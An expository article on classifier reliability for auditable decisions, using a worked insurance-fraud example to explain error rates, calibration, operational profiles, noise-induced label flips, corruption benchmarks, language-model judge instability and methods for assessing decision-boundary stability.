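# Reliability of Classifiers under Noise and Distribution Shift as a Condition for Auditable Decisions

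## Classifiers as parts of decision systems, and what reliability means

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into classes by a rule fitted to past examples. Insurers use classifiers to flag claims that look fraudulent, hospitals use them to rank patients by risk, and online platforms use them to screen messages. Classifiers are right most of the time, but the organisation that runs one has to answer for individual decisions when a customer complains or an auditor asks why two similar claims were treated differently. How much an outsider can learn by checking those decisions (their auditability) depends in part on how the classifier behaves when its inputs are noisy and when its cases no longer resemble the ones its developer tested it on. Accuracy, reliability, robustness and consistency are four different measurements of a classifier, although the words are close to synonyms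 in everyday speech, and a system can do well on one while failing another.

### From a claim to an action

An imaginary insurer receives 100,000 claims a month, of which 5% are fraudulent. Each claim reaches the classifier as a row of features, such as the amount, the age of the policy and the number of earlier claims. The fitted rule turns this row into a score between 0 and 1, which is higher for more suspicious claims. The insurer must also choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the program labels every claim at or above it "fraudulent" and every claim below it "honest". The label then triggers an action, which is investigation for claims labelled fraudulent and immediate payment for the rest. The classifier, threshold and action together make up a decision component, one part of the larger system by which the insurer settles claims.

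The threshold is a business choice more than a mathematical one. If the insurer lowers it to 0.3, investigators catch more fraud but also bother more honest customers, even though the fitted rule stays the same.

If a classifier used only two features, such as claim amount and policy age, one could plot every possible claim as a point on a graph. The claims that score 0.5 or more would fill some region of the graph, and the edge of that region is the decision boundary, where the label changes. Real classifiers can have hundreds of features, so nobody can draw their boundaries, but a trivial difference in the input can still change the label of a claim close to the boundary. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes the distance between score and boundary as a possible measure of confidence. The measure is rough because, as the paper also notes, some neural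 networks give very confident scores to inputs far from anything in their training data.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the insurer's classifier flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones. A month then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Honest | 1,900 | 93,100 | 95,000 |
| Total | 6,400 | 93,600 | 100,000 |

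The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that the classifier misses (500 out of 5,000, or 10%). The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags (1,900 out of 95,000, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent (4,500 out of 6,400, or about 70%). About 30% of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 2%, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by nineteen to one.

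Calibration concerns a classifier's scores rather than its labels. Scores are well calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of claims scoring about 0.8 turn out to be fraudulent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the equivalent property for AI agents. They sort cases into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. If the insurer's 0.8 bin held 1,000 claims and only 600 proved fraudulent, the gap for that bin would be 0.2, and a manager who planned staffing from the scores would hire too many investigators. Good calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. A program that gave every claim a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated for this insurer but could not distinguish fraudulent claims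 from legitimate ones.

### What a held-out test shows

The developer usually estimates the 90% and the 2% from past claims whose true labels are known. The developer fits the classifier on some of these claims, runs it on the rest, and counts its errors. Because the held-out claims played no part in the fitting, the count shows whether the classifier works on new claims or only reproduces the labels it was fitted to.

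The calculation applies only to new claims of the same kind, because it assumes that the held-out claims and all future claims are independent draws from a single distribution. Khokhar and colleagues think this assumption holds only for a very small set of static, standalone systems. An insurer's system is not one of these, because fraudsters change their methods and the company starts selling a new kind of policy.

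A test set can also be unrepresentative from the start. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that developers normally collect training data in a balanced way because they want the model to do well on every class. Suppose the insurer had tested the classifier on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest claims. It would have flagged 900 of the fraudulent claims and 20 of the honest ones, giving a precision of about 98% and an overall error rate of 6%, instead of the 2.4% in the table above. Neither figure would apply to the insurer's actual month, although both would be correct for the test set.

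The size of the test sample also matters, mostly when the reliability target is strict. According to *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000), a tester needs about 4,600 representative uses without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. (A program with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure per use would pass that many with probability 0.999 to the power 4,600, or about 1%.) For one failure in 10,000, the tester needs about 46,000. The insurer's classifier is wrong on about one claim in forty, so a random sample of 3,000 labelled claims would estimate its overall error rate to within roughly half a percentage point, though getting a representative sample is harder than getting a large enough one.

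### Reliability as a probability

Software engineers defined reliability long before it became a concern in machine learning. The American National Standards Institute defines it as the probability that software runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition.

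Probability applies to software reliability even though a program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a faulty program always fails on the inputs that trigger the fault, but nobody knows in advance which inputs those are or when they will arrive, so the failures seem random to the user. The same is true of a fitted classifier. Apart from the small run-to-run variation that some models and hardware add, the randomness comes from the claims that arrive.

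Engineers describe those arrivals with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the software meets in use. Zhao and colleagues use it to define the probability of misclassification per input. For inputs that one can list, it is a sum:

λ = Σₓ I(x) · Op(x)

Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 otherwise. Reliability on a single claim is then 1 − λ. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) proves that for a two-class model, if every mistake counts as one, λ equals what machine learning theorists call the generalisation error, the expected error on new cases.

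For the insurer, λ is 2,400 wrong labels in 100,000, or 2.4%. The chance of having no errors falls quickly as the number of claims grows. If errors are independent, a batch of 100 claims has only about a 9% chance of containing none.

The number λ depends on both the classifier and the profile. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of motor claims and 8% of travel claims, and four in five claims are motor claims. Then λ is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%, as before. If the insurer takes over a travel company and the mix becomes half and half, λ rises to 4.5%, even though the program is unchanged and its accuracy on the old test set is still 97.6%. Reliability is a prediction about future cases, so accuracy on a fixed set of past cases supports it only as far as those cases resemble the future ones.

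A reliability claim needs more than a profile. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that such a claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that average benchmark accuracy cannot replace these. The definition of failure matters because counting every wrong label as one failure treats missing a fraud of fifty pounds, missing a fraud of fifty thousand and sending an investigator to an honest person's home as equally serious. Littlewood and Strigini would define failure by its effect on the user, regardless of the program's written specification.

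*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that "reliability" has no standard definition and that its meaning varies between industries. Rabanser and colleagues use the term to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and deliberately keep these separate from raw accuracy. Their scheme suits the study of agents whose behaviour varies between runs. For decisions that someone may later have to defend, the older definition has the advantage of including whether the label was right.

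### Robustness and consistency

Robustness means maintaining performance under stated changes. The changes have to be stated because no test could establish that performance holds "under any condition", the
 wording of a technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC that Bayram and Ahmed (2024) cite in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the EU's AI Act, a robustness requirement should specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes in the input it has to withstand. The insurer might require that the false negative rate stay below 12% when customers photograph their receipts with a phone instead of scanning them. An engineer who has the photographs and the true labels can check that in an afternoon.

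A classifier can have either robustness or reliability without the other. One that misses 40% of fraud whether the documents are clean scans or blurred photographs is robust to blur but unreliable. Another might perform very badly on blurred photographs and still be highly reliable at an insurer whose customers rarely send them.

Consistency is a weaker requirement, namely that the classifier gives the same label to equivalent cases. The label should not change if a customer submits the same claim twice or a clerk types the date in another format. Testing this only requires comparing labels with each other, so nobody has to find out which claims were really fraudulent. Consistency is therefore easy to measure, which makes it tempting to use as a substitute for properties that are harder to measure.

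A classifier can be consistent and robust without being reliable. A program that labels every claim "honest" is perfectly consistent, because no typing error, blurred receipt or second run will change its label. It is also robust, since its accuracy stays at 95% however the receipts change, as long as 5% of claims are fraudulent. Yet it detects no fraud. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels every picture "dogs", and conclude that evidence of robustness supports a claim of reliability only if the unchanged label is correct.

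The same gap appears in the formula that Rabanser and colleagues use for consistency of outcome. For each task, they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula is a correct measure of repeatability, but its scores need to be reported with the success rate.

The always-honest program is less reliable than the insurer's real classifier, but by less than one might expect, with λ at 5% for the program and 2.4% for the classifier. The gap is much wider if failure is defined as a fraudulent claim that nobody investigates. The program then fails on 100% of fraudulent claims and the real classifier on 10%.

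### The component and the system around it

Everything so far describes the decision component. Customers and regulators deal with the whole system, which can fail much less often than the classifier inside it, or more often.

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives a worked case of the first kind. An aircraft taxiing at an airport carries a camera, and a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in the images so that the system can warn the crew. The safety target allows fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000. The network alone doesn't have to meet this target, because the system combines its outputs for 12 images. It confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least 6 images, so it misses a sign only when the network fails on 7 or more. With a miss rate of 10% per image, the binomial formula puts the probability of that at about 5 in 100,000, well within the target.

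The calculation assumes, as Pai states, that misses are independent from one image to the next. Fog would violate this assumption. If whatever hides the sign in one image hid it in all twelve, the system would miss one sign in ten, just as the network does, and voting would not improve on that rate.

Review by investigators reduces the insurer's wrongful findings of fraud but increases the number of frauds it misses. Suppose investigators clear 95% of the honest claims that reach them and confirm 90% of the fraudulent ones. Wrongful findings of fraud fall from 1,900 to 95 a month. But investigators never see the 500 fraudulent claims that the classifier missed, and they fail to confirm 450 of the 4,500 that it caught. The system's false negative rate is therefore 19%, almost double the classifier's 10%. The 95% figure also assumes that investigators judge claims independently. If they rely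 on the classifier's score (automation bias, which Pan and colleagues list among the human conditions behind failures), they will tend to be wrong about the same customers as the classifier.

A safeguard can also start earlier, with a classifier that declines to label doubtful cases and hands them to something else. Khokhar and colleagues base their proposal on this idea. A car that cannot read a road sign can consult its GPS data or alert the driver, and many control systems can simply stop, though an aircraft in flight cannot. The benefit of declining depends on whether the system has another way to handle the case. Khokhar and colleagues also note that a component that declines every case is useless, even though it makes no errors.

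A system can also fail when every part appears to work. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant whose search function retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician follows it, and the repair is wrong. Testing each part in isolation might well have found no fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a component's reliability depends on its usage profile. That profile changes with the system, so a good record in one system does not establish reliability in another. For example, a fraud classifier's three good years at one insurer are evidence of how it performs on that insurer's claims, which may differ from those of a competitor that buys it.

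## Operational noise and decisions that flip

Operational noise is unintended variation in a classifier's inputs, processing or computation that leaves the correct label unchanged. An insurance claim is no more or less fraudulent because a customer's photo of a receipt is blurry or a clerk types £1,250 as £1,260. If the classifier's label changes anyway, the insurer has treated the same facts differently and will have trouble explaining why to the customer. Such changes can be common even in a classifier whose accuracy looks stable.

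### Where the noise comes from

The most familiar source of noise is the input. Sensors have measurement error, people mistype, and forms arrive with blank fields. A blank forces the program to assume something. If it replaces a missing policy age with the average, it will treat a week-old policy as a mature one.

The software that prepares the input can also add noise. The developer computed the training features from a database of settled claims, but the live system computes them from the form as it arrives, often with different code. Suppose the training code counted policy age in completed months and the live code rounds up. A ten-week-old policy has an age of two months in training and three in use. A held-out test cannot reveal the mismatch, because the held-out claims went through the training code too. Unlike typing errors, which go in both directions, this mismatch makes almost every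 policy look older, so its effects do not average out.

Wrong labels don't change the incoming claim, but in test data they distort the measured accuracy. If 3% of the labels in the insurer's test set were wrong at random, a classifier that is right on 97.6% of claims would appear to be right on about 94.7%. Wrong labels in training data distort the fitted rule, and the model that performs best on clean data may lose the most performance. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compared X-ray classifiers built on three pretrained image models while replacing a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than one without it. The classifier built on DINOv3, a recent general-purpose image model, started with the highest AUROC, 90.3%. With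 40% of the labels corrupted, it had lost 12.4 points and ranked last, while one built on an older model had lost only 5.6.

The computation itself can also vary. Some classifiers use random numbers by design, others give slightly different results because of the way computers round, and language models vary for both reasons.

None of these sources is trying to change the label. A fraudster who rewords a claim until it gets through is doing something else, and the difference shows in the mathematics. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write robustness to ordinary corruption as an average:

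E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here f is the classifier, x an input, y its true label, and c a corruption drawn according to how often it occurs. Robustness to an adversary is a minimum:

min_{‖δ‖ < b} P( f(x + δ) = y )

Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that remains after the most damaging change δ of size less than b. Suppose a form allows 1,000 different typing errors and exactly one of them would turn a "fraudulent" label into "honest". A careless clerk makes that error once in 1,000 mistakes on average, but a fraudster who can experiment will use it every time. A good result for random errors therefore doesn't establish a good result for deliberate ones, or vice versa. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already learned to bypass still gave substantial protection against common perturbations.

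### Why accuracy hides flips

Consider a classifier that is right on 920 of 1,000 cases. Its operator runs the same cases again with a little noise in the inputs and finds that it is right on 920 again. The two runs might compare like this:

| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without noise | 890 | 30 | 920 |
| Wrong without noise | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

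Accuracy is 92% both times, yet 60 people got a different decision. The flip rate is the share of cases whose label changes when only noise, the run or the model version changes, so here it is 6%. (With more than two classes it could be higher, because some of the 50 cases that were wrong twice might have moved from one wrong label to another.)

Accuracy doesn't reflect these flips because it changes only with the difference between the two groups of 30, while the flip rate depends on their sum. If a two-class classifier has 92% accuracy in both runs, the flip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 16%, reaching 16% when the 80 errors in one run fall on entirely different people from the 80 in the other. The insurer's classifier, which is wrong on 2.4% of claims, could in principle change its label on 4,800 claims a month while its error rate stayed the same. Accuracy can fall only if labels change,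 so the flip rate is always at least as large as the drop in accuracy.

A manager who plans staffing can ignore flips that cancel out, but a customer whose claim switched from payment to investigation is not helped when another customer's claim switches the other way.

### Testing with artificial corruptions

A noise test starts from cases with known labels and a list of disturbances that happen in practice. The insurer could take 3,000 settled claims and blur the receipts at several strengths, from a barely visible blur to one that makes them hard to read. The true label of each claim stays fixed. For each disturbance and strength, the tester separately reports how far accuracy fell and how many of the classifier's labels changed.

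Hendrycks and Dietterich turned this procedure into the standard benchmarks for image classifiers. They worked from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, including motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the test images. To allow for some corruptions being harder than others, they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline:

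CE_c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

E(s, c) is the error rate under corruption c at severity s, and the sums run over the five severities. Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the mean Corruption Error (mCE), which is 100 for AlexNet by definition.

A low mCE can be misleading, because a network that makes fewer errors on all images will also make fewer on corrupted ones. The relative version therefore subtracts the error on clean images first:

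Relative CE_c = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

Suppose fog raises a network's error from 24% to 60% and AlexNet's from 44% to 80%. The network's Corruption Error is 75, an apparent improvement, but both networks' errors rose by 36 points, so the relative figure is 100. The actual results in 2019 were similar. ResNet-50, then a widely used network, had an error of 23.9% on clean images against AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7, but the relative measure showed almost no improvement. Years of progress in accuracy had barely changed the sensitivity to corruption.

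ImageNet-P measures flips. Each test image becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames in which the picture changes very slightly, for instance by tilting or brightening a little at a time. The Flip Probability is the share of steps at which the label changes:

FP = 1 / [m(n − 1)] · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾) ]

There are m sequences of n frames, j runs from 2 to n, and the bracket equals 1 when two neighbouring frames get different labels. In sequences of random noise, the frames have no natural order, so each one is compared with the clean first image instead. The formula does not use the true label. Other work (and the table above) would call this Flip Probability a flip rate, but Hendrycks and Dietterich use "Flip Rate" for the same number divided by AlexNet's. A Flip Rate of 60% therefore means 60% as many flips as AlexNet, and the number of flips cannot be worked out from it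 alone.

Recent papers still use these benchmarks. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C robustness among the models it compared, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tests image models on CIFAR-10-C, a version with much smaller images. A good score is evidence of robustness to those particular corruptions on ordinary photographs, but not necessarily to other kinds of noise. DINOv3, for example, was the least robust to wrong labels in the X-ray study. An insurer would learn more by testing a classifier on its own blurred receipts.

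### Testing the errors a real record contains

Most of the insurer's data are numbers and categories in a table, for which there is no standard set of corruptions. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, propose modeling the plausible errors separately for each case. One of their motivating examples is an insurer that rejects an applicant and wants to show, when the applicant objects, that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision.

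The method starts with an expert describing how far the recorded values might be from the true ones. For numbers, this description can be a normal distribution, with correlations where errors tend to occur together, and for categories, a table of the probabilities that one value is recorded in place of another. A program then draws many alternative versions of the case from this description, runs the classifier on them, and counts how many get a different label from the original. If 3,100 out of 10,000 versions of a claim change label, the claim's flip probability is 31%, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. Scher and Trügler call the remaining 69% the real-world robustness of the prediction. The method doesn't require access to the classifier's internals or the case's true label.

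Scher and Trügler show that the distance from a case to the nearest point where the label changes can rank cases wrongly by their chance of flipping, so measuring it is not a reliable substitute for sampling. Suppose a rule flags a claim only if both the amount and the number of earlier claims are above certain limits, and assume for simplicity that the errors in the two values are independent and normally distributed. A claim one standard deviation above the amount limit and far above the other has a 16% chance of flipping. A claim one standard deviation above both limits is just as far from a change of label, but its chance of flipping is 29% because an error in either value can remove the flag. For a linear classifier, the shape of the boundary does not cause this problem, but the distance still ignores that some errors are more likely than others. The next section discusses such distances,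 or margins.

Their most realistic test concerns fog at Graz airport in Austria. A small neural network used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility would be below 10 km. The weather data included ten alternative reconstructions for every hour, so the researchers could estimate each hour's input error instead of assuming it. For many hours, the prediction was almost certain to stay the same despite this error, and it was not more likely than not to change for any hour.

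Few organisations have error estimates this good. The insurer would have to estimate how often its clerks mistype amounts, perhaps by having two people enter the same forms, and the flip probabilities can be no more accurate than that estimate. In one of the paper's simpler experiments, changing the assumed correlations between errors changed the robustness scores. The sampling also becomes impractical with very many features, as in images. Like any test of consistency, the method does not show whether the original prediction was right.

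### Language models that change their answers

A large language model acts as a classifier when someone asks it to assign one of two labels to a claim letter. Much of the recent evidence on how often such labels change comes from "judges", models that pick the better of two answers to a question or declare a tie.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word. At a setting called temperature 1, it draws a word at random according to these probabilities, so the label can differ between runs. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable word, but the label can still differ because of rounding, which depends on how additions are grouped. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A commercial service processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and *Detent* (2026) explains that the grouping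 of additions for each request depends on the batch. The last digits of a claim's score can therefore depend on how many other customers sent requests at the same moment. This can change the label only when two labels are almost equally probable.

*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this batch effect from differences that appear when an operator changes the hardware or software, and from variation between runs under identical conditions. It describes the usual cause of that run-to-run variation as uncommon in current language models. An operator can remove the batch effect by using calculation routines that always add numbers in the same order. *LLM-42* (2026) finds this approach a poor fit for real services, partly because it requires maintaining a second set of routines, and suggests that this is why deterministic operation is largely confined to debugging and verification. *Detent*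 describes its system as running at near-normal speed, so deterministic operation may be becoming more practical.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judge models on one cloud platform, ten times each on identical inputs, at temperature 0 and with the model version fixed. The flip rate was the share of pairs of runs that disagreed, averaged over all comparisons. On a benchmark with 5,000 comparisons, it was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On another benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7%. The study did not separate the effect of batching from other possible causes. The true rates may also be higher, since the platform might sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of computing a new one. Because the rates varied so much on a single platform, an organisation that uses another model would have to measure that model's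 flip rate itself.

Each judge compared ten candidate models with a fixed opponent. Flips in one direction offset flips in the other, so the totals hardly changed, and no candidate's overall win or loss changed in any of the reruns. These real data show the same pattern as the table of 1,000 cases.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found higher rates under looser conditions. Two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the majority verdict. At temperature 0, the two models' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Part of the 13.6% came from answer order rather than random sampling, because the order varied from run to run and one of the judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, which makes this a stress test. Rewording the instructions while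 keeping their meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, although these covered only ten questions.

The two studies calculate flip rates differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Suppose a judge splits seven to three over ten runs. Yagubyan would report 30%, the share of runs in the minority. Ayyagari would report 47%, the share of pairs of runs that disagree (21 of 45). A contract that specifies a flip rate should also specify the formula.

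Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces random variation but does not correct a consistent preference for the first answer. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 runs agreed with the vote over all 50 runs 95% of the time on average.

### How much of the instability is chance?

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, report that over 80% of the instability they measured comes from "sampling stochasticity" and the rest from distribution shift. The study's design does not support generalising this result. If the result did hold generally, organisations could worry much less about unusual inputs and spend the money on repeated runs.

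The classifiers are detectors that read a language model's written reasoning and decide whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. The researchers took 750 questions and altered the reasoning in ways meant to preserve the correct verdict, such as paraphrasing or translating it. They counted how often each of six detectors changed its verdict. They then trained four copies of each detector from different random seeds, which set a network's starting state and the order of its training data. They treated disagreement between the copies as the part of the verdict changes due to chance and attributed the rest to the altered text.

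| Detector | Verdicts changed | Part due to seeds | Seeds' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-consistency | 28.2% | 23.2% | 82% |
| Biasing-features | 31.0% | 9.3% | 30% |
| Counterfactual | 28.0% | 8.4% | 30% |
| Instance-level | 27.0% | 8.1% | 30% |
| Hidden-state | 25.0% | 7.5% | 30% |
| SIFT (the paper's own) | 10.2% | 2.8% | 27% |

The paper says that the 80% share applies across all detectors, but its results show it for only one. Pooled over all six, the share is about 40%. Four of the detectors have a share of exactly 30%, which separate measurements would rarely produce, so those rows also warrant caution.

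"Sampling" is also an unfortunate word here, because the chance component comes from retraining. An insurer that fits one classifier and keeps it wouldn't see this variation until it fitted the next version. The label "distribution shift" is similarly unfortunate, because paraphrasing doesn't change the correct verdict and so counts as operational noise by the definition used here. Changes to the text accounted for most of the flips in five of the six detectors. The study gives some support for averaging the scores of four copies of a detector as a simple remedy. This improved the detectors by roughly the same amount on the paper's combined measure of stability and sensitivity, and brought an ordinary detector almost level with a single copy of the new one.

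### Cases that strain the definition

A change to an input counts as noise only if the correct label stays the same, which can be hard to decide. Suppose a policy began on 1 March, the customer had an accident on 4 March, and a smudge makes the 1 look like a 7. On paper the accident now comes before the policy, and any careful reader would send the claim to an investigator. If "correct" refers to the facts, the smudge is noise and the flipped decision is a failure, but if it refers to what the document supports, the correct label has changed and the classifier's decision should change too.

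When the insurer estimates the reliability of the whole system, it should compare the decisions with the facts of the claim, because the customer is entitled to payment whatever the scan looks like. This comparison would be unfair in a test of the classifier alone, because it would penalise the classifier for not using information it never received. A tester can handle this by showing the damaged documents to people who have not seen the originals and reporting separately the cases where they no longer reach the original answer. ImageNet-C divides a classifier's errors by a baseline's, which adjusts for the difficulty of corruptions such as fog but still counts pictures whose subject nobody could recognise.

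The tester should also check that the label changes when the facts change, because a program that calls every claim honest would otherwise get a perfect score. Mohammad and colleagues included alterations meant to reverse the verdict, and the attribution-consistency detector responded correctly to only 35% of them.

A claim that scores exactly at the 0.5 threshold will land on each side about half the time if noise is as likely to raise its score as to lower it. A better classifier may leave fewer claims near the threshold, but there will usually be a few as long as scores vary continuously and some claims fall on each side. Ayyagari's results show that flips can be concentrated in a small share of cases. In the larger test of 5,000 comparisons, 87.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results never changed in ten runs. For the comparisons that did change, pairs of runs disagreed about 40% of the time,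 and half of these comparisons split three to seven or closer.

It therefore makes more sense to find the unstable cases and treat them differently than to aim for a flip rate of zero. Scher and Trügler suggest giving the less robust predictions to a person. If 2,000 of the insurer's monthly claims had a flip probability above 10%, checking them all would add at most about a third to the 6,400 claims investigators already see. It would take less work to store the first label and return it whenever the same claim comes back. That makes the decision repeatable for anyone who later replays it from the logs, but the customer's result still depended partly on chance.

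## How the stability of a decision boundary is assessed

A classifier's label can change because a small change in the input moves a case across the decision boundary, or because the developer fits a new model and the boundary itself moves. If an insurer uses a threshold of 0.5, a claim that its current classifier scores at 0.75 is fairly safe from typing errors, but another equally accurate model might score it at 0.4. A claim that all equally accurate models score at 0.52 gets the same label from each of them, but a blurry receipt could still change the label. An organisation that wants stable decisions has to test for both kinds of change.

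### Margins and flip probabilities

The simplest measure of stability under input changes is the score margin m, the distance between a case's score and the threshold. Suppose operational noise adds a random error to the score, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. A claim that scores 0.5 + m loses its "fraudulent" label if the error is below −m. Dividing by s gives the probability of a flip:

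P(flip) = Φ(−m / s)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The same formula applies to a claim that lies m below the threshold. If s is 0.02, a claim with a margin of 0.05 has a flip probability of Φ(−2.5), or about 0.6%. With a margin of 0.01, the probability is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%.

A margin indicates little about stability unless it is compared with the effect of noise on the score. If a developer halved every score's distance from 0.5, the labels would not change, and neither would the flip probabilities, because the effect of noise would halve along with the margins. The insurer can estimate s by scanning the same documents several times and measuring how much the scores vary. It should use claims near the threshold, because many classifiers pass a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 0.5, so a given typing error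 moves a score near 0.5 further than an extreme one.

The number of flips in a month depends on how many claims score close to the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the insurer's 100,000 monthly claims are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, a density of 20,000 claims per unit of score. Adding up Φ(−m/s) over the claims on both sides gives about 0.8 × density × s, or 320 flips. If only 500 claims fell in that band, the same noise would flip about 80. Two classifiers with the same error rate can differ in how many claims they score near the threshold, so a developer can reduce flips either by reducing the noise or by choosing a model that leaves fewer real cases near its boundary.

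Testers can also measure the margin in the input, as the distance d from the case to the boundary. For a linear classifier the two approaches agree. If independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ affects every feature, the flip probability is Φ(−d/σ). But most boundaries are curved and their shape is not known in advance, so testers can sample changes around a case, combine many of these local results over the operational profile, or prove that no change below a certain size alters the label.

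### Sampling around a case

Scher and Trügler's method runs the classifier on randomly altered versions of a case to estimate the flip probability, which is the chance that such an alteration changes the label. It makes no assumption about the shape of the decision boundary. If none of 1,000 versions changes label, the tester can be 95% confident that the flip probability is below about 0.3%. With 10,000 unchanged versions, the limit falls to about 0.03%.

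The limit never reaches zero, so sampling cannot rule out a rare change of label that a fraudster might find.

Simple sampling is also slow when flips are rare. If the probability of a flip is one in a million, a tester needs around ten million runs to see ten flips. In their image experiments, Zhao and colleagues used multilevel splitting, which first finds altered inputs that come somewhat closer to changing the label, then samples around those, and repeats the process. The small probability is then calculated as a product of larger ones. For example, one in a million can be split into six steps of one in ten, and a tester can estimate each step from a few thousand samples.

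### Weighting local results by the operational profile

A result for one claim, or for a hundred chosen ones, doesn't establish how the classifier performs on the insurer's whole workload. Zhao and colleagues propose dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells, testing the classifier within each cell, and weighting the results by how often real cases fall there:

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier mislabels. The sum of Opᵢλᵢ over all cells is the probability of misclassification from the definition of reliability. This method must therefore determine the correct label in each cell, which a pure consistency test does not have to do.

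It does so by keeping the cells small. If the closest two cases with different true labels are a distance r apart, every input in a cell narrower than r should have the same true label. The tester estimates r from labelled data and then treats each cell according to what it contains:

- If the labelled cases in a cell all agree, their label applies to the whole cell.
- If they disagree, the estimate of r was too large, and the tester assumes that the classifier is always wrong there.
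- If the cell is empty, the tester samples inputs from it and takes the classifier's own most common label as the truth.

The weights Opᵢ come from a smoothed map of where past cases fell. Computing them requires no labels, so the insurer could use all its claims, not only the investigated ones.

Zhao and colleagues first applied the method to points on a square they divided into 62,500 cells, then to two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

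| Data | Error on test set | Average error per cell | Weighted estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For the square, weighting by the profile makes the estimate over 60% higher than the plain average, because the decision boundary runs through the area where the points are densest. On MNIST, weighting lowers the estimate below the plain average, because few images fall into the cells with the most errors.

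The figure of 0.49% for the square may be too low. Zhao and colleagues assume that the data represent the operational profile, and if so, the 1.80% error on the test set is already a fair estimate of λ. They attribute such gaps to the robustness of models trained on simple data. The gap may also arise because the method labels empty cells using the classifier's own predictions, so it counts no errors in an empty cell that the classifier mislabels entirely.

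The stated upper bound on λ, 0.4899% with 97.5% confidence, follows from the paper's formula only if the numbers listed as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is about 0.88%. There is no bound for the images because the researchers left out the variances.

Every additional feature multiplies the number of cells. Splitting each of 20 features into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ cells, too many to test. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed the images to 8 or 16 numbers each and tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At their reported speed of 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 run would take about 43 hours on a single machine. They suggest covering, for example, 99% of the profile and assuming that the classifier is always wrong on the rest. This assumption is safe but makes a strict target harder to meet, since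 a classifier with an error rate of 2.4% on the tested cells would get an estimate of about 3.4%.

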